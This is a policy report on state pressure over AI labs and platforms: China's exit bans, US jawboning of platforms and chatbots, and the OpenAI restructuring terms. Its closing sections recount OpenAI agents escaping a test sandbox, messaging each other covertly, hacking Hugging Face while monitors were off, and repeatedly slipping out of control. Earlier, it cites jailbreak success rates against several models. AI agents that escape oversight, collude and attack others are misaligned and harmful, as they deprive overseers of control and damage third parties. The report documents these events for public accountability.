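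The *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism, 2026), in force since 15 September 2026, lets the commerce ministry and other central agencies stop a citizen from leaving China if that person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no stated time limit, while two other kinds of exit ban in the same article last between six months and three years. The agency must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could cover almost any dispute over frontier AI.

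The written rule is narrower than the reported practice. Song and Guan, lawyers at Han Kun, stress that the rule requires a violation and that officials may not bar people from leaving merely because of their job or employer. Yet the approval system Bloomberg describes applies to people because of their work. Song and Guan also distinguish an organisation's own approval procedures from a formal exit ban. An engineer who breaks an employer's travel rule may face trouble at work, but border officers will stop one who is under a formal ban.

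By 6 November, the consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) had found no implementing rules for the provision and no reported use of it, so it is hard to judge how officials will interpret it. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

### Beijing's reasons

The government has said little in public about why it restricts AI staff. The industry ministry did not respond when Bloomberg asked. The official announcement of the exit regulation, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), gives general aims, such as protecting travellers' rights and safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests".

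Unnamed officials and others close to the matter have been more specific. They fear that researchers will reveal technical secrets, that American companies will buy valuable technology, and that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations. The last fear has a precedent. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the United States' request, and she did not return to China for nearly three years.

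Beijing may simply want to keep its engineers. American companies offer some AI researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, an Australian computing society, that China's attempt to stop them leaving was hardly surprising. But the policy could backfire. heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* suggests that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) quotes Damien Ma of Carnegie China as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

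None of these reasons is about making models less dangerous. The limits may help a little with model security by making it harder for engineers to take know-how abroad. They do much less to protect the weights, which a thief could copy over a network.

### What the labs do about safety

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), signed a set of safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models could do. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, which resembled pledges that Western labs and Zhipu had made in Seoul that May.

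Published plans for severe risks are rarer. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the best-known Chinese one in July 2025 with the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. Their framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Among the companies, Alibaba has published a report on its alignment work, attack testing and content-screening tools, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

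DeepSeek said very little about safety testing when it released R1 in January 2025. When *Nature* published a paper on the model that September, DeepSeek added an evaluation, which rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and roughly level with that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The evaluation found R1 considerably safer with an external filter, but people who download the weights can run it without that filter.

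Outside testers found DeepSeek's safeguards weak. In early 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated attack to try 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and all 50 succeeded. The same method succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview and 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1, so weak safeguards were not unique to Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common attack, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI is not neutral, but its finding agrees with Cisco's.

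The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The table shows its 2025 grades and the underlying scores.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
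| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba | not graded | D− (0.98) |

The Chinese companies trailed the three leading American labs by a wide margin, but by December they were close to xAI and Meta. Companies score higher on the index for disclosure and self-regulation, which the institute acknowledged are less common among Chinese companies, which rely more on state rules. A low grade can therefore result from either weak safety practices or limited disclosure.

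More recent signs are mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August its risk indices rose severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. Concordia also monitors American models, so these trends are not specific to China. In the autumn Concordia reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on using Moonshot AI's Kimi for cyberattacks.

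### How fast labs comply

The evidence that China's AI labs adopt safety measures as soon as Beijing asks is limited to demands that are inexpensive to meet and easy to check. People who admire China's system, and some who fear it, assume that the labs respond this way to every demand. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their export registrations within days. But labelling AI-generated content is also fairly inexpensive, and in 2026 the internet regulator still had to sanction the video app Jianying and the image generator Jimeng for breaking the labelling rules. Both belong to ByteDance, which has enough money to comply.

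Companies may also have some influence over the rules before they take effect. China's final regulation on AI companions relaxed several of the draft's requirements, though it strengthened protections for children and banned virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The safety steps of autumn 2026 could be a response to state pressure. In September, Concordia reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's biological risks. The same issue covered Z.ai's staged release. Officials had also been talking to Z.ai and ByteDance since at least July about controlling access to powerful models. But Western labs were already staging their releases, and a company that sells models to businesses has its own reasons to avoid a reputation for helping hackers. Without a record of what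 officials asked for, the timing only suggests that pressure played a part.

The Manus case shows that Beijing can get much more when it wants to. Within about four months of the order, it had undone a $2 billion sale to one of the world's richest companies. There are no reported cases of Beijing using an exit ban or a blocked deal to obtain a safety test. If Chinese labs are slow to address dangerous abilities, a likely reason is that the state has not yet demanded much of them.

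### Contact with foreign researchers

Travel limits could harm safety by cutting Chinese engineers off from foreign researchers who work on the same problems. Much practical knowledge, such as which tests mislead and which safeguards fail in use, never appears in published papers. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, calls this the "tacit layer" and says it stops spreading when people stop travelling. Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders but thinks students and mid-career engineers will find it harder. The approval rule may partly reverse that pattern, because it targets the people at the top.

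Still, the labs remain open to outsiders in several ways. Foreign researchers can download Chinese models and test them, as Cisco did. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who warns of catastrophic risks, took part in Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026. China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes is CnAISDA, a network of universities and research bodies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as an important channel for discussing frontier risks, but says it faces obstacles at home and growing tension abroad.

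These channels mostly connect academics and officials. An engineer at DeepSeek who knows why a safeguard failed may not take part, and may be wary of explaining the failure to a foreigner if doing so could count as a technology transfer. American visa restrictions, as well as Beijing's limits, keep Chinese researchers away from conferences. Nobody has published a measure of how many safety meetings or joint projects Beijing's travel rules have prevented. The rules have probably made contact slower and more cautious, but there is no good evidence that they have ended it.

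### Speed and self-reliance

Beijing also wants its labs to catch up with the United States without depending on it. In April 2026 the planning commission and other agencies told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to reject American money in new funding rounds unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web. That leaves less capital for everything, including safety work that brings in no revenue. If a lab also has limited computing power, testing takes up computing time it could use for its next model.

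This argument is plausible, but the grades don't clearly support it. Meta and xAI had far more money and better access to chips than Z.ai, yet by December 2025 all three scored about the same. Competition seems to make safety a lower priority in both countries, whether or not the government demands self-reliance. Beijing's attention to safety also hasn't faded as its ambitions have grown. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a new confidence among China's leaders after R1, and the two later versions of the safety framework came out after that.

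Beijing would face a harder choice if a Chinese model could match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have such a model before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Chinese labs would lose some of the foreign users they have won with cheap, open models if they held it back, but releasing its weights would give the same abilities to anyone who wanted to attack Chinese networks.

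## US political pressure on social media platforms and chatbots

American officials also press technology companies to change what they publish, although the First Amendment forbids the government from suppressing lawful speech. In 2021 the Biden administration pushed Facebook and other platforms to restrict posts about Covid-19. Donald Trump and other Republicans pushed the platforms to restrict less, and have since made similar demands about chatbots. Congressional investigators obtained tens of thousands of documents about the Covid-19 dispute, so the public can read what executives wrote to one another while deciding how to respond.

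### Biden's officials and Covid-19 posts

Facebook was moderating health claims well before Joe Biden took office, by removing posts, labelling them or showing them to fewer people. It had removed some false health claims since 2018 and began deleting posts about fake Covid-19 cures in January 2020, according to the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). In early 2021, White House officials asked it to moderate more. They complained about particular posts and asked how Facebook handled them. They also publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

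The House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024) gives the fullest account of how the companies reacted. Republican staff wrote it to show that the White House had coerced the companies, and they chose quotations to fit, but the emails it quotes are still good evidence. In April 2021 Andy Slavitt, a senior adviser to Biden, was "outraged" that Facebook had not removed a post comparing the Covid vaccines to asbestos. Nick Clegg, who ran the company's global affairs, answered that removing it would encroach on the traditional limits of free expression in America. Facebook's staff still reconsidered their plan for a 25% cut in the reach of some posts that discouraged vaccination. They discussed cutting it by 50% or even 80%, or removing the posts.

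The dispute peaked in July, when Biden made his "killing people" remark. Facebook's staff wrote a memo on content that the White House seemed to want removed but the company was unwilling to remove, including true reports of side effects, jokes about the vaccines and criticism of the government. The policy team advised against removing this content, and Clegg agreed. But he also warned colleagues that relations with the White House would keep getting worse if the company did nothing more than explain itself better. He wrote that Facebook should look for ways to respond "given the bigger fish we have to fry" with the administration. Those larger issues included the transfer of personal data across borders, which Facebook's business in Europe depended on and which American officials were then renegotiating with the European Union.

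In early August Facebook's leaders asked for tougher options, and an employee attributed the request to "continued criticism" from the administration. By 20 August Clegg had told the surgeon general about new restrictions, aimed mainly at 12 people. A campaign group blamed these people for most anti-vaccine content, but Facebook had calculated that they accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related posts.

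Amazon yielded faster. The White House complained about anti-vaccine books on 2 March 2021, and a week later Amazon stopped promoting them. Employees wrote at the time that the company did so because of criticism from the administration. In September, YouTube sent the White House a draft of a stricter vaccine policy and asked for comments before finalising it.

These emails are about as strong as evidence of informal pressure gets, because employees named the cause before anyone had a reason to disguise it. They explain the timing and targets of Facebook's August measures but not its whole Covid-19 policy, which began under Trump. Facebook also kept refusing to remove jokes and true stories. Removing them would probably have done Facebook more harm, since users would hardly notice a few links losing reach but might resent the removal of their own jokes.

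Facebook gave in on one subject that turned out not to matter much to the White House. In February 2021, after what an employee called "tense conversations" with the new administration, it began removing claims that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. It stopped removing them in May. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, then told colleagues that the company would often regret lowering its standards because of pressure from an administration "in either direction".

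In an August 2024 letter to Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta to take down Covid-19 content, including humour and satire, and that he regretted not being more outspoken about it, AP reported. He also wrote that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down" (Fortune, 2024). Republicans celebrated his account of the pressure but mostly ignored his acknowledgement that the decisions were Meta's.

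Zuckerberg wrote the letter under pressure too. Jordan's committee had threatened to hold him in contempt of Congress, and Trump, who was running for president again, had threatened him with prison. Still, the letter, as quoted by The Hill, and the 2021 email both contain the words "in either direction", so he did not invent the regret for Jordan.

### Trump's threats and Meta's reversal

In May 2020, during his first term, Trump accused the platforms of silencing conservatives and said the government would "strongly regulate" them or close them down, as Lakier recounts. By 2024 he was threatening Zuckerberg personally. Zuckerberg and his wife had given about $400 million to help local offices run the 2020 election, and Trump claimed the money had been used against him. In his September 2024 book *Save America*, Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would spend "the rest of his life in prison" if he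 did anything illegal in that year's election.

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and have users add notes to misleading posts instead. Meta also relaxed its rules on immigration and gender, and focused its automated filters on illegal content and the most serious violations. When a reporter asked Trump that day whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said "probably".

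Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought after it suspended his accounts in 2021. About $22 million was for his presidential library. Trump had argued that Democratic politicians forced the platforms to silence him, but a judge dismissed his similar case against Twitter in 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had told Zuckerberg over dinner that he could not be "brought into the tent" until the lawsuit was resolved. X, formerly Twitter, settled for about $10 million that February, and YouTube for $24.5 million in September.

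Meta had business reasons for loosening its rules. Zuckerberg had said for years that platforms should not decide what was true. Meta's filters took down many harmless posts, and X had cut back its own moderation long before. Zuckerberg also wanted the US government's help against European regulators, and said so when he announced the changes. Meta might well have made many of these changes under a different president, though probably not in the same month.

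The settlement is better evidence of pressure, because Meta paid a large sum to end a case it had a good chance of winning. Meta may have hoped the government would drop its antitrust case in return, but the government took that case to trial that April and lost in November.

### How long the rules lasted

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* attributes moderation reversals at Meta, X and YouTube to conservative pressure. The dates complicate the idea that moderation followed the party in power.

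| Rule | Began | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: outside fact-checking in the US | December 2016 (Obama) | January 2025 (Biden) |
| Twitter: action against false Covid-19 claims | March 2020 (Trump) | November 2022 (Biden) |
| YouTube: removal of false claims of fraud in the 2020 election | December 2020 (Trump) | June 2023 (Biden) |
| Facebook: removal of claims that Covid-19 was man-made | February 2021 (Biden) | May 2021 (Biden) |

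The companies dropped all four rules while Biden was still president. Twitter dropped its rule a month after Elon Musk bought the company. YouTube dropped its rule five months after Republicans took control of the House of Representatives and Jordan began issuing subpoenas. Meta acted after Trump won the election but before he took office, and it seems to have done so partly to comply in advance with what he would want and partly because the change suited its business. The companies seem to have responded more to their owners' views and to whoever they expected to hold power next than to the sitting president.

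The platforms also kept enforcing their Covid-19 rules after the pressure that had tightened them eased. The Supreme Court noted that officials' contacts with the platforms had subsided considerably by 2022. But a company could easily reverse the rules once it wanted to, because they were only company policy, unlike China's 30% rule for online lenders.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

US officials may criticise a company, even harshly, and ask it to change, but they may not threaten it in order to suppress speech that the government has no power to ban. Three Supreme Court cases set out this rule and show how hard it is to enforce.

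In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island state commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, even though it could not ban books or prosecute anyone itself. The commission sent book distributors lists of titles it objected to and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its copies to the publishers.

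*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York. After a school shooting in 2018, she allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA, which campaigns for gun rights, could sue her. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true and did not decide whether Vullo had made the threat.

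Lakier reads *Vullo* to mean that an official breaks the law by intentionally using a threat or a promised benefit to suppress protected speech, even if the threat is mild or the company ignores it. Before *Vullo*, many lower courts asked whether the threat was strong enough to overwhelm the company. Lakier concedes that some judges may miss the change, because the Court did not expressly reject those earlier decisions.

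It can still be hard to tell a request from a threat. *The Future of Government Pressure on Social Media Platforms* (Volokh, 2024) compares how lower courts have handled officials' letters. In one case, a New York City welfare official asked department stores not to sell a board game that mocked people on benefits, and the court saw only a sincere appeal. In another, the president of Staten Island asked a billboard company to discuss an anti-gay message and mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" the company earned there. The court held that a jury could find an implied threat, even though he did not regulate billboards.

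Volokh suggests borrowing an idea from labour law. Courts assume that workers will notice hints in their employer's words that an outsider would miss, because they depend on the employer for their living. A company may notice hints from its regulator in the same way. This would be especially true of a frontier lab that needs officials' permission to release a model or sell it abroad.

### Why *Murthy* failed

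Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of Biden administration officials over the pressure on platforms. A federal appeals court found that some officials had probably coerced the companies. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which is the right to bring a case in federal court.

To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Because the platforms, not the officials, had restricted the posts, each plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a platform about a topic before the platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. Most plaintiffs could not show this. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, came closest, but Facebook had begun restricting her posts before nearly all of its contacts with the White House and the public health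 agency.

The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, so past harm was not enough. They had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause new restrictions, but officials' contacts with the platforms had already subsided. An order might not have helped them, because the platforms could have kept the same rules by choice.

The Court never decided whether Biden's officials had broken the law, though both parties sometimes speak as if it had. Even extensive disclosure of evidence had not settled whether the platforms would have acted without government pressure. The House committee published its most revealing emails only weeks before the ruling, and the plaintiffs had built their case without many of them.

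### Why companies rarely sue

A platform that officials have threatened directly could sue over the threat itself, without proving that it gave in. But companies hardly ever do this, Lakier argues, because those officials can also block their mergers, audit their taxes or open investigations. Users whose posts are removed have more reason to sue but often never learn that an official was involved. Those who do find out usually cannot get damages from federal officials, and a court order against future pressure does little to remedy harm already done.

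The later history of *Vullo* supports the argument. In July 2025 an appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim against Vullo because it found that the law in 2018 was not clear enough for her to know she was breaking it. The NRA could not collect damages from her even though it had won a unanimous Supreme Court ruling. Anthropic is an exception to the silence among AI companies. It sued over its supply-chain-risk designation and won an early ruling that the government had probably retaliated illegally.

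Lakier wants officials or companies to disclose their contacts with each other, Congress to allow damages against federal officials, and lawmakers to give regulators less discretion to punish companies. The JAWBONE Act, now before Congress, would do some of this. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2026, citing both the Biden administration's Covid-19 campaign and newer complaints about Trump's officials. One complaint was that Brendan Carr, the head of the broadcasting regulator, had warned broadcasters to act against the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, saying "we can do this the easy way or the hard way".

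Calvert's *The JAWBONE Act* (2026) describes a bill covering government coercion of social media companies, broadcasters and providers of AI systems. Victims could sue for damages even if the attempted coercion failed. Officials would have to log certain contacts with these companies, and the public could read summaries online. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 16 September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026). The institute urged the full Senate to pass it quickly.

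The disclosure rule may be more useful than the right to sue, because it would not depend on a company's willingness to challenge officials and would create records that outsiders could compare with the company's later actions. It would do little to stop officials from making threats publicly, such as on television.

### The same pressure on chatbots

In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published a report accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. The staff objected to efforts to make companies reduce bias and misinformation in their models, which the administration had presented as part of making AI safe. In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to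 the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, made nearly the opposite complaint that July. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested this might break the state's consumer protection law and demanded a wide range of internal documents. Bailey had led Missouri's case in *Murthy*, in which two states sued over the same kind of pressure.

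Lakier told Platformer that Bailey could not use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how companies' products describe Trump. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous", but pointed out that such letters can succeed without a lawsuit, because the documents may embarrass a company into changing its policy. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment or did not reply, and no lab publicly defended its right to let a chatbot criticise the president.

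Two weeks later, on 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty, and it must be ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the government can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

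A government may choose what it buys, so the order is on firmer legal ground than Bailey's letters. It also does not directly regulate the chatbots the public uses. But a lab that trains one main model for all its customers has a reason to make it acceptable to the largest customers. Days before the order, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Compliance need not be expensive, because the order lets suppliers show neutrality by disclosing, for example, a model's standing instructions and test results.

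The labs paid more public attention to political bias in 2025. In February OpenAI revised its published rules for model behaviour to stress intellectual freedom. In April Meta said that leading language models had historically leaned left, and that its new Llama 4 refused under 2% of questions on contested political topics, down from 7% for an earlier version. In October OpenAI published a bias test of about 500 questions and reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Anthropic published its own test of even-handedness in November.

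Political pressure cannot explain all of these changes. OpenAI and Meta made their first changes before the order, though after Trump's election. Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. The labs also want customers of every political persuasion, and they had seen Google ridiculed in February 2024, when its Gemini model drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. The ridicule led Google to stop Gemini from making images of people within days, without a government order. The purchasing rules probably had more effect on which tests labs published than on whether they worked on bias.

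None of these demands was for labs to weaken their controls on cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they did make some other safety work politically risky. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST, the standards agency, to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guide to managing AI risks. A lab that had used the guide to justify testing in those areas lost some official support for it.

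The First Amendment gives labs only partial protection from this pressure. It helps most when an official wants a chatbot to give different political answers, although courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. It is much less likely to help when a regulator privately asks a lab to delay a release or run another test for dangerous abilities. Officials therefore have more freedom to press labs to strengthen or drop the safety measures that matter most.

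## State attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, to accept a change in its corporate form. Before accepting it, they made the company agree to written safety terms. They had this power under charity law because a nonprofit controls OpenAI. A year later, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, both attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and Bonta then sued it.

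### Charity law as leverage

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. By 2024 its leaders wanted to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. This would make it easier to attract investors.

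A charity must use its assets for its purpose. If it doesn't, an attorney general can sue, but the people the charity is supposed to help usually cannot. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California law also lets Bonta supervise charities that are incorporated elsewhere but do business or hold assets in the state. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records OpenAI's promises to the state, cites this law as the basis of Bonta's authority.

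Neither official licenses such deals, but either could have asked a court to block this one, for example by arguing that the nonprofit was giving up control of OpenAI for too little. Jennings said publicly that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

OpenAI might have won a lawsuit over the restructuring, especially against Bonta. In a May 2025 letter to him, OpenAI (2025) defended its plan against a petition that also raised questions about the scope of his authority and whether California or Delaware law applied. But even a weak lawsuit could have caused a long delay, and the Japanese investor SoftBank was free to cut its investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025.

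### How the plan changed

Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. That December OpenAI proposed a typical public benefit corporation alongside a separate nonprofit devoted to philanthropy. The nonprofit would have had no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped that plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also credited talks with the two offices, along with advice from civic leaders. His acknowledgement is good evidence that the attorneys general influenced the decision. OpenAI also faced pressure from former employees, who opposed the plan, and from Elon Musk, a co-founder,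 who was suing to stop it.

The review also let the two officials raise other subjects. In September 2025 they met OpenAI's lawyers in Delaware and then wrote that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to the Associated Press' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). The only mention of teenagers in the final California terms is that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to them and others.

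The table compares OpenAI's first plan with the terms that both states accepted in October 2025.

| | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | Shareholders, as in a typical company | The nonprofit alone |
| What directors weigh on safety | The public benefit, balanced against investors' and other interests | Only the mission |
| Who oversees safety | The company | A committee of the nonprofit's board |
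| What the nonprofit does | Philanthropy | Philanthropy and oversight of the company |

The states won much more than OpenAI had first offered, but less than the public was already formally entitled to. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the overall result "a major loss for the public". The restructuring removed a cap on investors' profits, and in return the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a share then worth about $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

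### What the terms require

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation normally have to balance investors' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In principle, a director who voted to skip a safety test because OpenAI might lose sales to a rival about to release a model would be violating the company's charter.

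The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as directors. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can order safeguards and halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety.

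The nonprofit's board had already given the committee its authority in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with current practice. The states added protection against reversing this without notice. OpenAI must tell Bonta in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

California also receives:

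- 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the rights of its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state;
- meetings with the company's senior staff every quarter, and with members of a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year;
- "timely information" about OpenAI's operations for those meetings;
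- repayment by the nonprofit of reasonable costs when the state reviews a change that requires notice.

Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. None of these terms requires OpenAI to warn either state before it releases a model, or to report a failed safety test. The states cannot halt a release themselves. A notice period gives an attorney general time to go to court but no veto, and the memorandum names San Francisco's Superior Court as the place to settle disputes.

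The promise of nonprofit control also has a gap, because that control lasts only as long as the nonprofit holds its special shares. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's own board decides whether to give them up.

Even so, these terms bind OpenAI more tightly than Facebook's vaccine rules bound Facebook, since those rules were only company policy. OpenAI needed legal approval, accepted written terms to get it, and still answers to the officials who negotiated them. The officials' authority over charities also gave them a firmer legal basis than Missouri's attorney general had for his letters about chatbots and Trump.

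### The committee since the deal

In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, found the testimony encouraging but lacked details of when and why the committee acted. The committee had these powers for more than a year before the states' terms, so the delays are not evidence that the terms changed anything.

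A harder test came that summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of its AI agents, which should have been unable to contact one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had missed several warnings:

- 12 May: agents began using an improvised message board inside the company's systems. A team noticed it that month but did not understand what it meant.
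- 27 June: staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- 4 July: agents crashed an internal server.
- 7 July: OpenAI, having patched the server, resumed its tests of hacking ability.

OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until Hugging Face had made the attack public. The monitors that normally read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

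The power to halt a release could not have prevented this attack, because the models were still being tested. The committee's broader approval right covers safety during development, so the committee might have been able to stop the tests. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right, and outsiders do not know whether the company told the committee about the earlier warnings.

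In August OpenAI paused some training and testing as its Astra model approached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but there is no public sign that the committee ordered the pause. The company's main safety policy called for extra safeguards at the critical level but did not specify them. OpenAI had not updated that policy since April 2025, so the policy did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

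That autumn OpenAI fired three safety employees whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, one confirmed being the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that examined the Hugging Face attack. The three dispute OpenAI's account. The California memorandum has no clause protecting staff who talk to outside evaluators, so the dismissals do not obviously breach it. They may still weaken the committee's oversight, since part-time directors depend on employees and outside testers to tell them about problems.

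### The investigations and California's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Baker reported on 2 November that Delaware had also served a subpoena (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

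On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI and the foundation whose control over the company he had worked to preserve. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

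OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. OpenAI announced new safeguards and published its technical report in August, before Bonta opened his formal investigation, so neither his subpoena nor his lawsuit could have prompted those steps. Fear of legal action may still have contributed, because attorneys general from several other states had already written to OpenAI about the attack on 4 August, in a letter from the Iowa Department of Justice (2026).

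The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the 2025 memorandum. Those laws apply to ordinary businesses, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against a lab that had never been a nonprofit. He may have avoided the memorandum because its main safety rule is hard to enforce. To prove a breach, he would have to show what directors were thinking about when they made a decision, or that they never considered the matter at all, which is harder to document than an unsafe test.

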